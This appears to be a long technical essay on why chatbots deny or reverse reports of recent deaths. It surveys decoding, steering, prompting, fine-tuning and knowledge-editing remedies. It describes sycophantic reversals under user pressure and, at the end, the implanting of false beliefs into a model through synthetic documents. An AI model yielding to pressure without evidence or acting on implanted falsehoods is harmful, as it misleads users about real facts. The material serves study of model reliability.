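*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models can do the task but misunderstand what the user wants. The paper's method reduced the loss considerably, which supports this view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to recover 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so the loss isn't inevitable. But these tasks involve incomplete instructions, whereas in the Kirk conversations the users' requests were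 clear and the models got a fact wrong.

Text that accumulates in a conversation can also change a model's opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models for a position, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its positions when the other model used factual arguments.

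In the reading tests, the models' answers changed even though nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models searched for material themselves, Grok 4 changed 10.8% and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. Moral and political questions often lack a single right answer, so the rates for a well-reported death should be much lower. The reading results still matter, because a user who discusses a dead politician's career for an hour fills the input with text about the time when the politician was alive.

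Such changes can also appear inside the model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) measured how clearly a model's internal state separated factual statements from false ones. This separation broke down in a conversation about chakras. It partly returned after a final exchange was added in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its own misleading answers, but it was still no better than chance. An apology like ChatGPT's to Blum is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer the next question correctly.

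### Random sampling

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns. If the model gives "he has died" a probability *p* and "he is alive" the rest, two independent answers will contradict each other with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

The chance that two independent replies disagree is 50% when the two answers are equally likely and 9.5% when *p*, the chance of a correct answer, is 95%. Even at 95%, 1,000 users who each asked once would get about 50 denials. So the dozen posts CBS News found could have come from a Grok that usually answered correctly, but nobody has reported how many times people asked.

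Sampling explains different answers to different users better than it explains reversals within a conversation. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave it no advice, only sampling and small differences in the prompt could change its choice. Their reported averages imply that it changed in about 12% of cases. When the first answer was visible, still without advice, the choice never changed. So a model that has just written "Kirk has died" is less likely to write the opposite by chance, as long as that sentence is still in its input.

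### Measuring good and bad changes

Counting how often a model changes its answer can't alone show whether it handles evidence well. The SYCON-Bench test challenges a model for five rounds and records when it first gives up its position and how many times it changes sides. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the user in that test never offers a valid reason to change, so a model that ignores good evidence looks as reliable as one that resists pressure without evidence. *SPINE* (2026) extends the challenges to as many as 25 turns and writes each one in response to the model's last reply, which makes the pressure more realistic.

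*HealthContradict* (2025) uses medical documents to measure the same two errors as *ClashEval*: keeping a wrong answer despite a correct document, and giving up a right answer for an incorrect one. These rates compare separate prompts, so they need an extension to follow a belief through a conversation. Three rates would cover the main cases:

- The *warranted reversal rate* is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer when new evidence makes the opposite answer more probable. It should be high.
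- The *unwarranted reversal rate* is the share of turns without new evidence in which the model changes its answer. It should be close to zero, since a belief should stay where it is when no evidence arrives.
- The *return rate* is the share of correct updates that the model later abandons for its stored belief without new evidence. It should also be close to zero.

Every return is also an unwarranted reversal, but counting returns separately shows how often the model falls back on outdated training rather than, for example, agreeing with a user who falsely claims that someone has died.

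Some answers change even without pressure. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measures this by replaying the same conversation with and without the line that applies pressure. If a model changes 12% of its answers after "That's a hoax" and 5% after a neutral request to answer again, the pressure accounts for 7 of the 12 percentage points.

### A five-turn example

Suppose that one year after the model's training cutoff, a user asks about the 84-year-old man from the worked example. The probability that he has died starts at 8.2% and rises to 99.9% after established outlets report his death. In the last turn, those outlets retract the report. The retraction is assumed to be 10,000 times as probable if he is alive as if he is dead, so it reduces the odds of death from about 852 to 1 to about 0.085 to 1, a probability of 7.8%.

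The table compares these probabilities with those an imaginary chatbot states. The penalty is the squared difference between the two, which is the part of the expected Brier score that the chatbot could have avoided.

| Turn | What happens | Probability of death on the evidence | Chatbot's stated probability | Penalty | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks where he lives, and the chatbot doesn't search | 8.2% | 1% | 0.005 | Right answer, too confident |
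| 2 | A search finds the report | 99.9% | 98% | below 0.001 | Warranted reversal |
| 3 | The user writes "That's a hoax" and gives no source | 99.9% | 95% | 0.002 | Keeps its answer, with a small unjustified drop |
| 4 | The user asks about his next speech after the software has removed the report | 99.9% | 2% | 0.958 | Unwarranted reversal and return to the stored belief |
| 5 | A search finds the retraction | 7.8% | 2% | 0.003 | Right answer, but no update to make |

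The chatbot had one chance to make a warranted reversal and made it, so its warranted reversal rate is 100%. It changed its answer in one of the two turns that contained no new evidence, so its unwarranted reversal rate is 50%. It abandoned its only correct update, so its return rate is 100%. One conversation is far too few for a real test, but the rates would be calculated the same way for thousands.

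An ideal chatbot would also change its answer twice, in turns 2 and 5, so counting changes gives it the same score as the chatbot in the table. A chatbot that always put the probability of death at 1% would never change its answer and would do best on a test of firmness. But its average penalty would be 0.59, about three times the 0.19 of the chatbot in the table.

Turn 5 shows why the score should depend on the evidence available at the time. The man turns out to be alive, so scoring answers only on whether they were true would reward the denial in turn 4. But the chatbot had no reason for that denial, and it would have made the same one if the report had been true.

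A tester could look for the cause of the fourth-turn reversal by repeating the turn with one change at a time. If the chatbot answers correctly once the report is back in its input, removing the report caused the error. If it still answers wrongly, the tester can replace the question about a speech with a neutral one, or put a clear statement of the death in the chatbot's previous answer. The tester needs to run each version many times, because a single different answer could be due to sampling.

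## Instructions, decoding and checks applied when the model answers

Developers can reduce several of these errors without retraining the model. The simplest way is to add instructions to its input. They can also change how software picks each word from the model's probabilities, adjust the model's internal state while it runs, or have the product check its sources before it answers.

### The date and the time that has passed

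The easiest measure is to tell the model today's date and its training cutoff, since it needs both to work out how much time has passed. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends one sentence that gives the cutoff as January 2025 and another that tells the model to follow the current date when it writes search queries. The second sentence ends with "Remember it is 2026 this year" and addresses the problem of queries that contain the wrong year and bring up old pages.

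These lines add only a few words to each conversation, but a year typed into the prompt becomes wrong on 1 January. Anthropic's prompts avoid this with a placeholder that software replaces with the current date. Google gives no figures for how much its sentences help. They probably help only partly, given what van Adrichem and colleagues found about verb tenses.

A developer can also remind the model that the world has changed since its training. The 24 July prompt in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells Claude to say so wherever its knowledge "could be superseded" and to direct the person to web search. If Claude followed this literally, it would attach a warning to every answer about a living person. The warnings would be accurate, but a user who saw the same one about a man of 31 and a man of 84 couldn't tell which answer needed checking.

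### Notices about single events

The same prompt contains a notice about an event after the model's cutoff of May 2026. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The notice gives these dates, links to Anthropic's statement, and explains that Claude knows of the events only from the notice. It tells Claude to confirm the events if asked, adding that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened", and to look for newer information when it can search.

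Willison (2026) says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. The prompt's general rule about later events would otherwise have required Claude to stay neutral on the suspension. The notice lets Claude answer plainly even when search is off, which matters because, according to Anthropic, the published prompt is used in some chats without web search. Developers who use Claude through the API have to write their own notices.

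A notice suits a few events that many users will ask about. This one is about 140 words long, so a hundred like it would add about 14,000 words to every conversation. Someone also has to write each notice and correct it if the facts change. Because this happens after the event, the model has no notice to use in the first hours.

Brave tried changing the system prompt of Leo, the AI assistant in its web browser, after Charlie Kirk's death. In the forum thread *Inaccurate information presented by Brave Leo AI*, a user complained that Leo, running a Claude Sonnet model, denied that Kirk had been assassinated. Brave's team reproduced the error in the official Claude and Qwen chats, so Leo was not the cause. The team said the Sonnet model's cutoff was July 2025, two months before Kirk died, but was "not sure why the models are so 100% adamant".

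Brave promised a "small tweak" to the prompt that day and expected the problem to continue until the AI companies updated their models. It doesn't appear to have published the new wording or reported whether it worked, so the case provides no evidence that a prompt change is enough. A newer model's training data would include Kirk's death, but the model would have the same problem with deaths after its own cutoff.

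### Instructions about documents

Other instructions tell the model how to treat what it retrieves. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may "revert to its training data" when the prompt contradicts real-world facts. For such cases, Google suggests strictly instructing the model to treat the supplied text as the limit of truth and use no knowledge of its own.

Jeripity Venkata's tests showed that this kind of instruction has a large effect. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, gave six open models passages with falsified answers and instructed them either to answer from the passage or to ignore it. Instructing a model to answer from the passage, rather than ignore it, multiplied the odds of the passage's answer relative to the memorized one by about 4 to about 4,400, depending on the model.

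A model told to treat the supplied text as the limit of truth would accept a true obituary. Under the same instruction, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist would accept the WKNA49 story about Trump's rabies, because it could not use anything it knows about the site. Google's wording also forbids the model to infer anything from the text. If a user asked where Cheney lives and the only document was his obituary, the model would have to reply that the information is not available, when it should point out that he has died. Google's guide warns elsewhere that a blanket ban on inference can stop a model from combining facts in a document.

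For pages that fail to open, the guide has a more useful suggestion, which is that the developer split the task in two. The model first checks that it can reach the source, and answers only if it can. In Google's example, the source is the home page of the New York Times, and the model must reply "No Info" and stop if it can't reach the page. With that rule, ChatGPT should have told Abernathy only that it couldn't open the Times link. The extra step takes a little time, and it works only if the model recognizes that the page failed to load.

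### Context-aware decoding

A model doesn't always follow instructions, so some researchers intervene where it chooses its words. Before each word, the model gives every candidate a score called a *logit*. Software converts the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*, which runs the model twice for each word, once with the document and once without, and combines the scores:

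new score = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and when it is zero the model answers as usual. The adjustment raises the scores of words that the document makes more likely and lowers those of words that the model favoured without it. If the document doesn't change the logits, the adjustment has no effect.

Suppose a model can answer only "alive" or "dead". Without a document, the logits are 4 for "alive" and 0 for "dead", which gives "dead" a probability of 1.8%. With a report of the death, they are 2 and 1, and the probability rises to 27%, so the model will still usually answer "alive". With α = 1, the new scores are:

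- alive: 2 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 0
- dead: 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2

The probability of "dead" is now 88%. The table adds other documents, again with made-up logits.

| Document | Logits for "alive" and "dead" | Ordinary decoding | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True report | 2 and 1 | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Equally convincing hoax | 2 and 1 | 27% | 62% | 88% |
| Hoax on a site the model partly distrusts | 3 and 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
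| Old profile in the present tense | 5 and 0 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The method amplifies a convincing hoax as much as a true report, because its formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. Even when the model gives only partial weight to a hoax, the method raises the probability of the hoax's claim from 12% to 50%. It also makes an old profile stronger evidence that the person is alive, although the profile should have no effect.

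If the model's probabilities are read as beliefs, then by Bayes' rule the true report multiplies the odds of death by e³, or about 20. Context-aware decoding raises that factor to the power 1 + α, so with α = 1 it becomes about 400. That would be right for two independent reports of equal strength, but there is only one. The method therefore counts each report more than once, which corrects a model that gives reports too little weight but makes a model that already weighs them properly overconfident.

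Shi and colleagues reported that the method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap, Longpre and colleagues' collection of altered passages. But these passages are false by design, so the increase also measures how much more often the model repeated a falsehood. On the original questions with unaltered passages, the same model improved from 23.8% to 34.0%, which is better evidence that the method helps with true documents.

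One of their examples is a news story about the death of an Irish actor, whom the story calls Lally. When asked for a summary, a model using ordinary decoding called him "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, neither of which came from the article. With context-aware decoding, it wrote that Lally, best known for the series *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*, had died in hospital on Tuesday. The method can also keep invented details out of a summary of a true report.

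### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

A fixed α causes errors when there is no conflict to correct. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets α separately for each word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document. This divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures for Llama 3 8B.

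| Test | Ordinary decoding | Fixed α = 1 | α set for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (altered passages) | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| TriviaQA | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Average of six tests | 60.4% | 49.1% | 62.5% |

The fixed setting scores highest by a wide margin on altered passages but loses more than half of its correct answers on TriviaQA. The adaptive version avoids most of that loss but improves the average by only about two points over ordinary decoding. It also does little in the two-word example, because a report that barely changes a strong prior prediction produces a small divergence and so gets a small boost. The divergence there is about 0.11, which raises the probability of "dead" from 27% to only 34%.

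*CoCoA* (2025) adds the model's confidence to the calculation. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, point out that all these methods assume the document always deserves more weight than the model would give it. To see what happens when that assumption is wrong, they collected facts each model reliably knew and facts it reliably got wrong, then supplied true or false documents. When the model was right and the document was false, ordinary decoding gave the right answer in only 1% to 5% of cases, and fixed-strength context-aware decoding in less than 1%.

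They also varied the balance between the two sources, but no fixed setting did well both when the model was wrong and when the document was wrong. For Llama 3 8B, increasing the document's weight from zero to three-quarters raised accuracy from 2% to 71% where the document was right and the model wrong, but lowered it from 92% to 18% where the document was wrong and the model right.

Their own method strengthens the document's influence if the model's top probability is higher with the document than without it. Otherwise, it shifts the model back towards its stored answer. When the documents were false, accuracy rose to between 16% and 33%. When the documents were true and corrected the model, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 75.0% for Llama 3 8B but fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for the other three models.

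Those averages may not hold for recent deaths of famous people. In the two-word example, the model is 98% confident in "alive" without the report. With the report, "alive" is still the top answer, at 73%. Because the report lowered the model's confidence, the method shifts the probabilities toward the stored belief, and the probability of "dead" falls from 27% to 21%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't account for how reliable the source is. Confidence is a poor substitute for reliability here, because a model can be highly confident in an outdated belief.

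*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) addresses documents that add nothing useful. Its method keeps the word the model would have chosen without the document if the model was already confident and the document hardly changes the probabilities. In one example, a model correctly answered that the United States normalized relations with China on 1 January 1979, but switched to 1978 when given a passage that mentioned a major announcement that year. The method kept the right date. It should also protect against stray details when a search returns an article about somebody else's death. But it could discard a true report if the model is confident in what it learned in training and the report hardly changes the probabilities.

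When context-aware decoding removes the document from the prompt for comparison, it also removes the instruction to use it. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects. They compare the full prompt with one version that has the opposite instruction and another that has an unrelated passage, and weight each comparison separately. On average across six models, this raised scores by 7.2 points on altered passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on altered passages but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it made 7.1% of previously right answers wrong, compared with 3.7% for the new method.

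The prompt asked the models to reply "unknown" when the passage didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the method raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the models still gave some other answer half the time. The improvement would help when a search finds only pages that don't settle whether someone has died.

The main drawback of these methods is the extra computing they need. Context-aware decoding and most of its variants run the model twice for every word, and the method by Lee and colleagues runs it three times. The methods also need the model's logits, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully expose. A company could use the methods in its own chatbot, and anyone can use them with an open model, but a developer who pays for access to GPT or Claude generally can't.

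### Reading a conflict from the model's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether an answer would come from the model's stored knowledge or from a contradicting statement in the prompt.

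In their main example, they told a model that a function it normally used no longer existed in Python, then asked it to write code. As with a report of a death, the old knowledge was correct until a particular event made it wrong. The three Llama 3 models they tested, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly kept using the removed function.

The researchers also tried false claims about capital cities, some worded as recent changes (a city "has just become" the capital). The 8-billion-parameter model followed 0.5% of the plain claims and 2.4% of those worded as changes. For the smallest model, wording the claims as changes cut the rate from 47.7% to 4.3%. Telling a model that something is new therefore doesn't reliably make it update.

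For each layer of the model, the probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. Probes worked well on the kind of question they were trained on. When the researchers trained them on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested them on code, accuracy in most layers was near 50%, which is chance. The highest accuracy in any layer was 80.65%, in the largest model, but a developer who had to pick a layer in advance might do worse. A probe for deaths would probably need training examples about deaths.

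A probe could trigger a search whenever an answer seems to come from stored knowledge even though the input contains a report of the death. A false alarm would delay the answer by only a few seconds. Using the probe to choose the answer would be riskier, because it detects only which source the model relied on, and either source could be wrong.

### Steering towards the document

Researchers can also add a *steering vector*, a list of numbers, to a model's activations at one layer to push its answers one way or another. To make one, Bae and colleagues averaged the activations separately for prompts with and without a conflict, took the difference, and kept only the part along the probe's direction.

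Steering towards the document changed 1% to 24% of the answers that hadn't followed it. The lowest rate was for the 8-billion-parameter model on capital cities, where its stored knowledge was very strong. Steering towards stored knowledge worked in 0% to 41% of cases. Steering therefore gives only weak control over answers, and it is weakest where the model's stored knowledge is strong, as it would be for a famous person.

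Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, got stronger effects from a similar method. They chose the layer where the average activations with and without a conflicting passage pointed in the most different directions, and tuned the strength on separate examples. With *h* for the activations, *v* for the average without the passage minus the average with it, and *β* for the strength, the change is:

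h′ = h + βv

A negative β steers the model towards the document, and a positive β steers it towards its stored answer. On NQ-Swap, steering towards the document raised the share of answers that followed the document from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The same direction also helped with tasks the researchers hadn't used to find it. On RGB, which supplies deliberately false documents, Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. On CRAG, whose web passages can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, the four models gained 1 to 2.5 points. CRAG's passages are much closer to what a chatbot retrieves after a death, so its small gains are a better guide to how much the direction would help in that case.

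Steering towards the document also lowered accuracy on questions without a conflicting passage, from a perfect score to between 86% and 92%. A product could switch steering on only when it detects a conflict, but detection is unreliable. Steering needs access to the model's activations, so like the decoding methods it is available only to companies for their own models and to users of open ones. Since the vector pushes the model towards whatever the document claims, steering is no better than context-aware decoding at telling an obituary from a hoax.

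### Dating and comparing sources

To make a model better at accepting true reports and rejecting false ones, a product has to use information that differs between them. It can do this by checking the sources before the model writes its answer. For each page it retrieves, it can record four things:

- whether the page describes the person as alive or dead
- the date of the event it describes
- the date of publication
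- where the page got its information

If a search returns one obituary and nine older profiles, the product can set aside every page published before the reported date of death. That leaves only the obituary, and the product then has to judge how reliable it is. Pages that copy one another count as one source.

Dates can also expose a hoax. If Trump had died on 7 June, as DuckDuckGo's answer claimed, no outlet could truthfully have reported him giving a speech on 10 June. For the man of 84, a report from established outlets makes death 99.9% likely. If an equally careful outlet then reports a speech he gave two days after his supposed death, that probability falls to about 15%, assuming such a report has a probability of 0.5 if he is alive and 0.0001 if he is dead. The product should therefore search for signs of life after the reported date as well as for more obituaries.

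The relevant date is that of the event, because publication dates can be misleading. A magazine may publish an interview weeks after recording it, and a website may put today's date on an old profile. If the product can't establish when an appearance took place, it shouldn't treat the appearance as evidence that the person is alive.

Giving the model each page separately is safer than giving it all ten at once. Google warns in its guide that when relevant information appears in several places, Gemini 3 can stop processing after the first match. If that match is an old profile, the model may never use the obituary. Ten separate readings take more time and computing than one, but each is short, and the product needs them only when the answer depends on whether somebody is alive. To use less time and computing, the product can follow Google's suggestion to put the question after the documents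 and tell the model to base its answer on all of them.

### A record kept across turns

A check helps only with the current answer unless the product saves its result. After confirming a death, the product can write a short record and put it in the model's input at every later turn, outside the text that it removes to save space. For example:

*Dick Cheney died on 3 November 2025. Source: Newsweek. Checked 5 November 2025.*

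Keeping a record addresses reversals that occur because a later question triggers no search or because the software has deleted the report. In turn 4 of the five-turn example, a record would have kept the essential fact in the chatbot's input. It would have added about a dozen words to each turn.

Lou and colleagues' results suggest why a fact shouldn't be left only where it first came up in a conversation. Their four models scored between 40% and 43% on LongMemEval, which tests whether models can use information from long conversation histories, and steering added only 1 to 2 points. Larger models should do better than these small ones, but repeating the fact next to the new question means the model doesn't have to find it.

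The model's own sentences can also serve as a record, because most models in Jeripity Venkata's test held to an answer more firmly when it appeared in their own turn. If a chatbot states the date of death and its source in the visible answer, and the product keeps that answer in the conversation, later objections without evidence should have less effect. The Opus 5 prompt notes that a user can switch models mid-conversation. The new model may have an earlier cutoff and a different stored belief, but it will still receive the record.

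A record can preserve a false report. If Search Assist had saved the story about Trump's rabies, it would have repeated the claim in every later answer. Each record therefore needs to include its source and the date it was last checked, and the product has to replace it when a retraction or a later sign of life appears. Anthropic's notice about the suspension has most of these features, including a link to the source and an instruction to look for newer information, but a person has to write it. A product that writes its own records should require more evidence to create one than to give a single answer with a named source, because a mistake in a record will affect every later answer.

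## Training models to update, and writing new facts into their weights

A developer who can change a model's weights might want the model to weigh any report well, including reports of deaths that happen after training, or might want to teach it that one particular person has died. These goals need different training, because a model can get better at weighing reports without learning who has died, and teaching it about one death doesn't improve how it judges the next report.

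### Right, wrong and irrelevant documents

The usual way to teach a model a skill like weighing evidence is *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Here each example would contain a question, a document and the answer the model should give. A model fine-tuned only on accurate documents can learn to repeat whatever it reads, and one fine-tuned only on false documents can learn to ignore them all. A useful set therefore mixes true obituaries with hoaxes about living people. It also needs documents that shouldn't change the answer, such as an old profile or the obituary of a namesake.

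The proportion of true reports in the training set matters too. In the worked example, 94.6% of established outlets' reports about 31-year-old men are true, compared with 3.4% of weak sources' reports. If a developer balances the set so that half of the reports from each kind of source are true, the model will learn to give reports from either kind a 50% chance of being true. The developer can avoid this by keeping the natural proportions, or by training the model to output the correct probability instead of "dead" or "alive".

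The test questions have to be about people who don't appear in the training examples. Otherwise a model could score well just by memorizing who has died.

### Imitating a Bayesian model

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models on the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The models' task was to recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the user chose one of three flights that differed in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the model had to work out the user's preferences from these choices. The program began with 624 equally likely sets of preferences and updated their probabilities after every choice.

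Most models without the extra training hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that such models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models. One version learned from an assistant that always knew the user's choice, and the other learned from the Bayesian program, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The training examples contained only flights. The table shows accuracy after the last round for Gemma 2 9B, where guessing would give 33%.

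| Task | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian program itself scored 81% on flights. Training on its guesses worked better than training on the correct answers for all three models, although for Qwen 2.5 7B the gap on web shopping was only three points.

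Wrong guesses teach better than right answers because nobody can know what the user wants after one round, so a model trained on the right answer learns to give an answer that the evidence doesn't support. The same would happen with deaths. If an anonymous post saying that a man of 31 has died turns out to be true, labelling the example "dead" teaches the model to trust anonymous posts. Labelling it "3.4%" instead teaches the model how likely such a post is to be true.

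The gains were smaller with real people. When 500 participants took the user's place, the untrained models did well from the start because people's preferences are fairly predictable, but these models didn't learn during the conversation. The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved from round to round, but they clearly beat the untrained ones only in some model families.

A model could also imitate the program's choices without holding anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, tested this on the same Gemma models. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the version trained on correct answers 69%. The researchers could use probes to recover the program's beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both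 versions, more accurately in the one trained on Bayesian guesses. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either version, as Bayes' rule requires. But both were overconfident, putting more probability on their top choice than the program did.

This is good evidence that models can learn to update, but the flight task is easier than judging whether someone has died. In the flight task, the model starts with no strong belief to overcome, and the simulated users always chose the flight they preferred. A chatbot that reads about a death has a very strong stored belief and has to work out how reliable each source is. Nobody has shown that training on the flight task helps a model do this.

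### Rewarding good answers

Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to make the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes the balance between an old belief and new evidence. They trained very small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer.

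By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failed try and 57% after two. Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% and 56% of the time, almost exactly matching those probabilities. Afterwards they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Training rewarded them for opening the chest, so they moved towards whichever tool was more likely to open it, which made them better at the game but worse calibrated.

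Rewarding correct answers about deaths should have the same effect. Under the earlier assumptions, a weak report makes it 63% likely that the 84-year-old man has died. "He has died" is then the best single answer, so the reward trains the model to give that answer every time without expressing doubt, even though it will be wrong in 37% of such cases.

The training can also fail to change a model that rarely switches tools. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns to switch only if it switches and wins in at least one of them. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching rare in the original games (1 in 232 decisions or fewer), none of 90 training runs learned it. Reinforcement learning made switching rarer still, because using the key still earned rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned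 to switch early.

These were tiny models in an invented world, so the numbers won't carry over to chatbots, but the mechanism probably will. If a model almost never accepts reports that a famous person has died, rewarding it for accepting true ones will do little. The developer would first have to fine-tune it on examples of accepting them.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can reward calibration directly by having the model state a confidence with its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward from a method called RLCR, by Damani and colleagues:

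R = z − (c − z)²

Here *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². It is highest when the model picks the more likely answer and states its true probability. For the 84-year-old man with a weak report, "dead, 63% sure" has an expected reward of 0.40, "dead, 100% sure" has 0.26, and "alive, 37% sure" has 0.14.

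This can run into the same problem as the hammer, because the model learns only from confidence values that it tries. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run of 437 training steps with a reward of this kind. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% throughout, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly, so it shows only that the method can fail. Fine-tuning the same model on examples worked much better, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 3 points.

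Another approach gives the model a required level of confidence and rewards it for declining to answer when its confidence is below that level. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), models trained this way declined more often as the requirement rose, whereas models trained with an older method behaved nearly the same at every level. This approach would suit deaths well because the developer could require about 95% confidence for them, as in the earlier calculation of harms, and much less for football scores.

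*DualStake* (2026) had research agents state their confidence in the evidence they had found and, separately, in their answer. Across eight sets of questions, confidence in the evidence better predicted whether the answer was right. Similarly, a chatbot that finds an obituary might give a more useful confidence rating if it rated the obituary before answering, instead of rating only its conclusion.

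All of these studies used ordinary benchmark questions. None rewarded calibrated confidence on true and false reports that contradict what the model learned in training, which a test on reports of deaths would have to do.

### What has to change when a head of government dies

A developer who wants a model to know about one death has to change more than one fact. Suppose a prime minister dies in office at 68. Her deputy now leads the government, her husband is a widower, and sentences about her need the past tense. Her age stays at 68, so a model that calculates it from the current date will be wrong from her next birthday on. Her date of birth, the laws she passed and the result of the last election stay the same.

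*Knowledge editing* tries to make such changes by altering a small part of the weights. The method ROME, for example, treats a feed-forward layer as a memory that links a subject to facts about it, and changes one of the layer's weight matrices:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The vector *v* responds to the model's internal representation of the subject, and *u* pushes the output towards the new answer. Ideally, the change has almost no effect on other subjects.

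*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first broad test of whether related facts change as well. The benchmark has six kinds of question, which the table applies to the prime minister.

| Test | What it checks | Example after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the new one | Her husband is a widower |
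| Compositionality I | The new fact combined with facts about the new answer | The head of government's birthplace is now the deputy's |
| Compositionality II | The new fact combined with facts about another subject | The deputy leads the country where the national museum stands |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the same subject | The answers are the same for her nickname |
| Preservation | Other correct entries in a list | Earlier prime ministers stay on the list of former leaders |
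| Relation specificity | Facts that shouldn't change | Her date of birth is the same |

The researchers tested three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion parameters. They counted an edit only if the model could then state the new fact, and a question only if the model could state its underlying facts before the edit. Even so, the edited models' accuracy averaged only 38% to 66%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. GPT-3, which the researchers could test only this way, averaged 78% to 90%. But with recent facts in the prompt, it answered only a third of the logical generalization questions correctly, partly because it often declined to answer.

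Logical generalization, which matters most for a death, was harder for well-known subjects. After ROME edits to the model GPT-J, it was 54% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects are connected to many more facts. In at least 68% of the failures they examined, the models gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or declined to answer, rather than just repeating the old answer.

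RippleEdits doesn't test everything a death changes. An answer counts as right if it contains the right name, so "The prime minister, who lives in the capital, is" can pass even when the tense is wrong. The models it tested are also old. AlphaEdit, a more recent method, still did badly in the newer tests described next.

### Training on synthetic documents

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts that present the new fact as true, and the developer trains the target model on them. This imitates how a model learns about a death in its original training.

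In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with persuasive system prompts. They measured *belief depth*, which is how far a model uses a claim in related reasoning, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally like facts it already knows. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

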